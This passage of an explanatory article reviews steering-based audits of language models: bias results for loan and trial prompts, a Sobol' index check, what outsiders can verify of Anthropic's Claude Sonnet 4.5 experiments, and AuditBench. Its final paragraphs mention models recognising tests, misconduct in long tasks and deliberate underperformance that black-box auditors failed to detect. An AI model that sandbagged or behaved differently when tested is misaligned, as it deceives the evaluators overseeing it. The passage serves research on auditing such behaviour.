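| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66, −2.15 | +1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

Strongly gendered names were used to check the steering result without editing any activations. Steering suggested that Llama-3.1-8B favoured women much more than the test that stated the applicant's gender had shown, and the names confirmed this. Fin-Llama3-8B, a model adapted for finance, seemed to disfavour women when the application stated their gender, but seemed to favour them when tested with steering or names. Names may also suggest age or ethnicity, so gender might not explain the whole difference.

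The sizes of the scores are harder to compare than their signs. The tests that use stated gender or names measure the whole difference between women and men, while the steering score measures the change from neutral to feminine, which is half of the steered range. Cyberey and colleagues also scaled λ to the range of gender signals in a separate set of texts, and that range may be wider than the range in a typical loan application. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score from names was close to the steering score only with names given exclusively to one sex, and fell to −1.26 with names over 90% one sex. The steering score may therefore describe the model's response to unusually strong cues.

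The results on race are less clear. In the simulated trials, steering with either of two vectors towards the models' representation of Black speakers raised conviction rates in all four models. But stating that the defendant was Black lowered the rates by 6 to 15 points compared with stating that the defendant was white. For Saul-7B, a legal model, the two vectors gave scores of 19.66 and 4.62, a gap that Cyberey and colleagues attribute partly to differences in layer and scaling.

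They take the disagreement between text-based tests as evidence that such tests are unreliable, but the models may also have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race explicitly. One of the vectors came from texts in different dialects, so it might represent informality as well as race. An auditor would do better to report all of these results than to treat the steering score as the true amount of bias.

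### Checking that other variables keep their influence

A gender vector could also change how the model uses an applicant's credit history. To look for this side effect, Cyberey and colleagues computed a Sobol' index for each variable in the application:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

The index is the share of the variation in the model's prediction y that variable xᵢ explains on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, credit history had an index of 0.33 without any change to gender and 0.34 under steering. For the five most influential variables in each model, steering changed the index by at most 0.01, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07.

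This is good evidence that steering did not change the relative importance of those variables. But the index is a ratio, so it would stay the same if steering halved every difference between applicants or raised every prediction by ten points. An auditor should also compare the predictions themselves and, as in any steering experiment, steer along random directions as a control.

### What outsiders can check

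Experiments on commercial models can answer questions that experiments on small models can't. A small model may rarely recognise a test or carry out a long task in which misconduct is possible. Even if it does, side effects vary so much between models that its results are weak evidence about a particular product. The developer can also compare snapshots from different stages of training, as Anthropic did.

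But readers have to take much of this evidence on trust, because Anthropic did not release the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders cannot rebuild the 14 vectors, try other steering strengths or add several hundred random controls. By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and investigator agent, and Cyberey and colleagues released their code and used open models, so others can repeat both studies.

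| What the outsider has | What she can check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary access to the model | Whether the unsteered model behaves as a steering experiment predicts, for example when names replace stated gender |
| Transcripts of the steered runs | Whether the judge scored them correctly, and how many replies the developer excluded as garbled |
| Permission to run her own vectors on the developer's computers | Whether the result holds with other vectors, strengths and controls |
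| Weights and construction texts | Whether the vectors came from the stated texts, and what else they change at other layers |

*AuditBench* is only limited evidence that auditors can manage without internal access. Its three best tools never read or edit activations, but they require the auditor to choose how a reply begins, generate messages as the user or bypass the chat format, which commercial services often don't allow. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.
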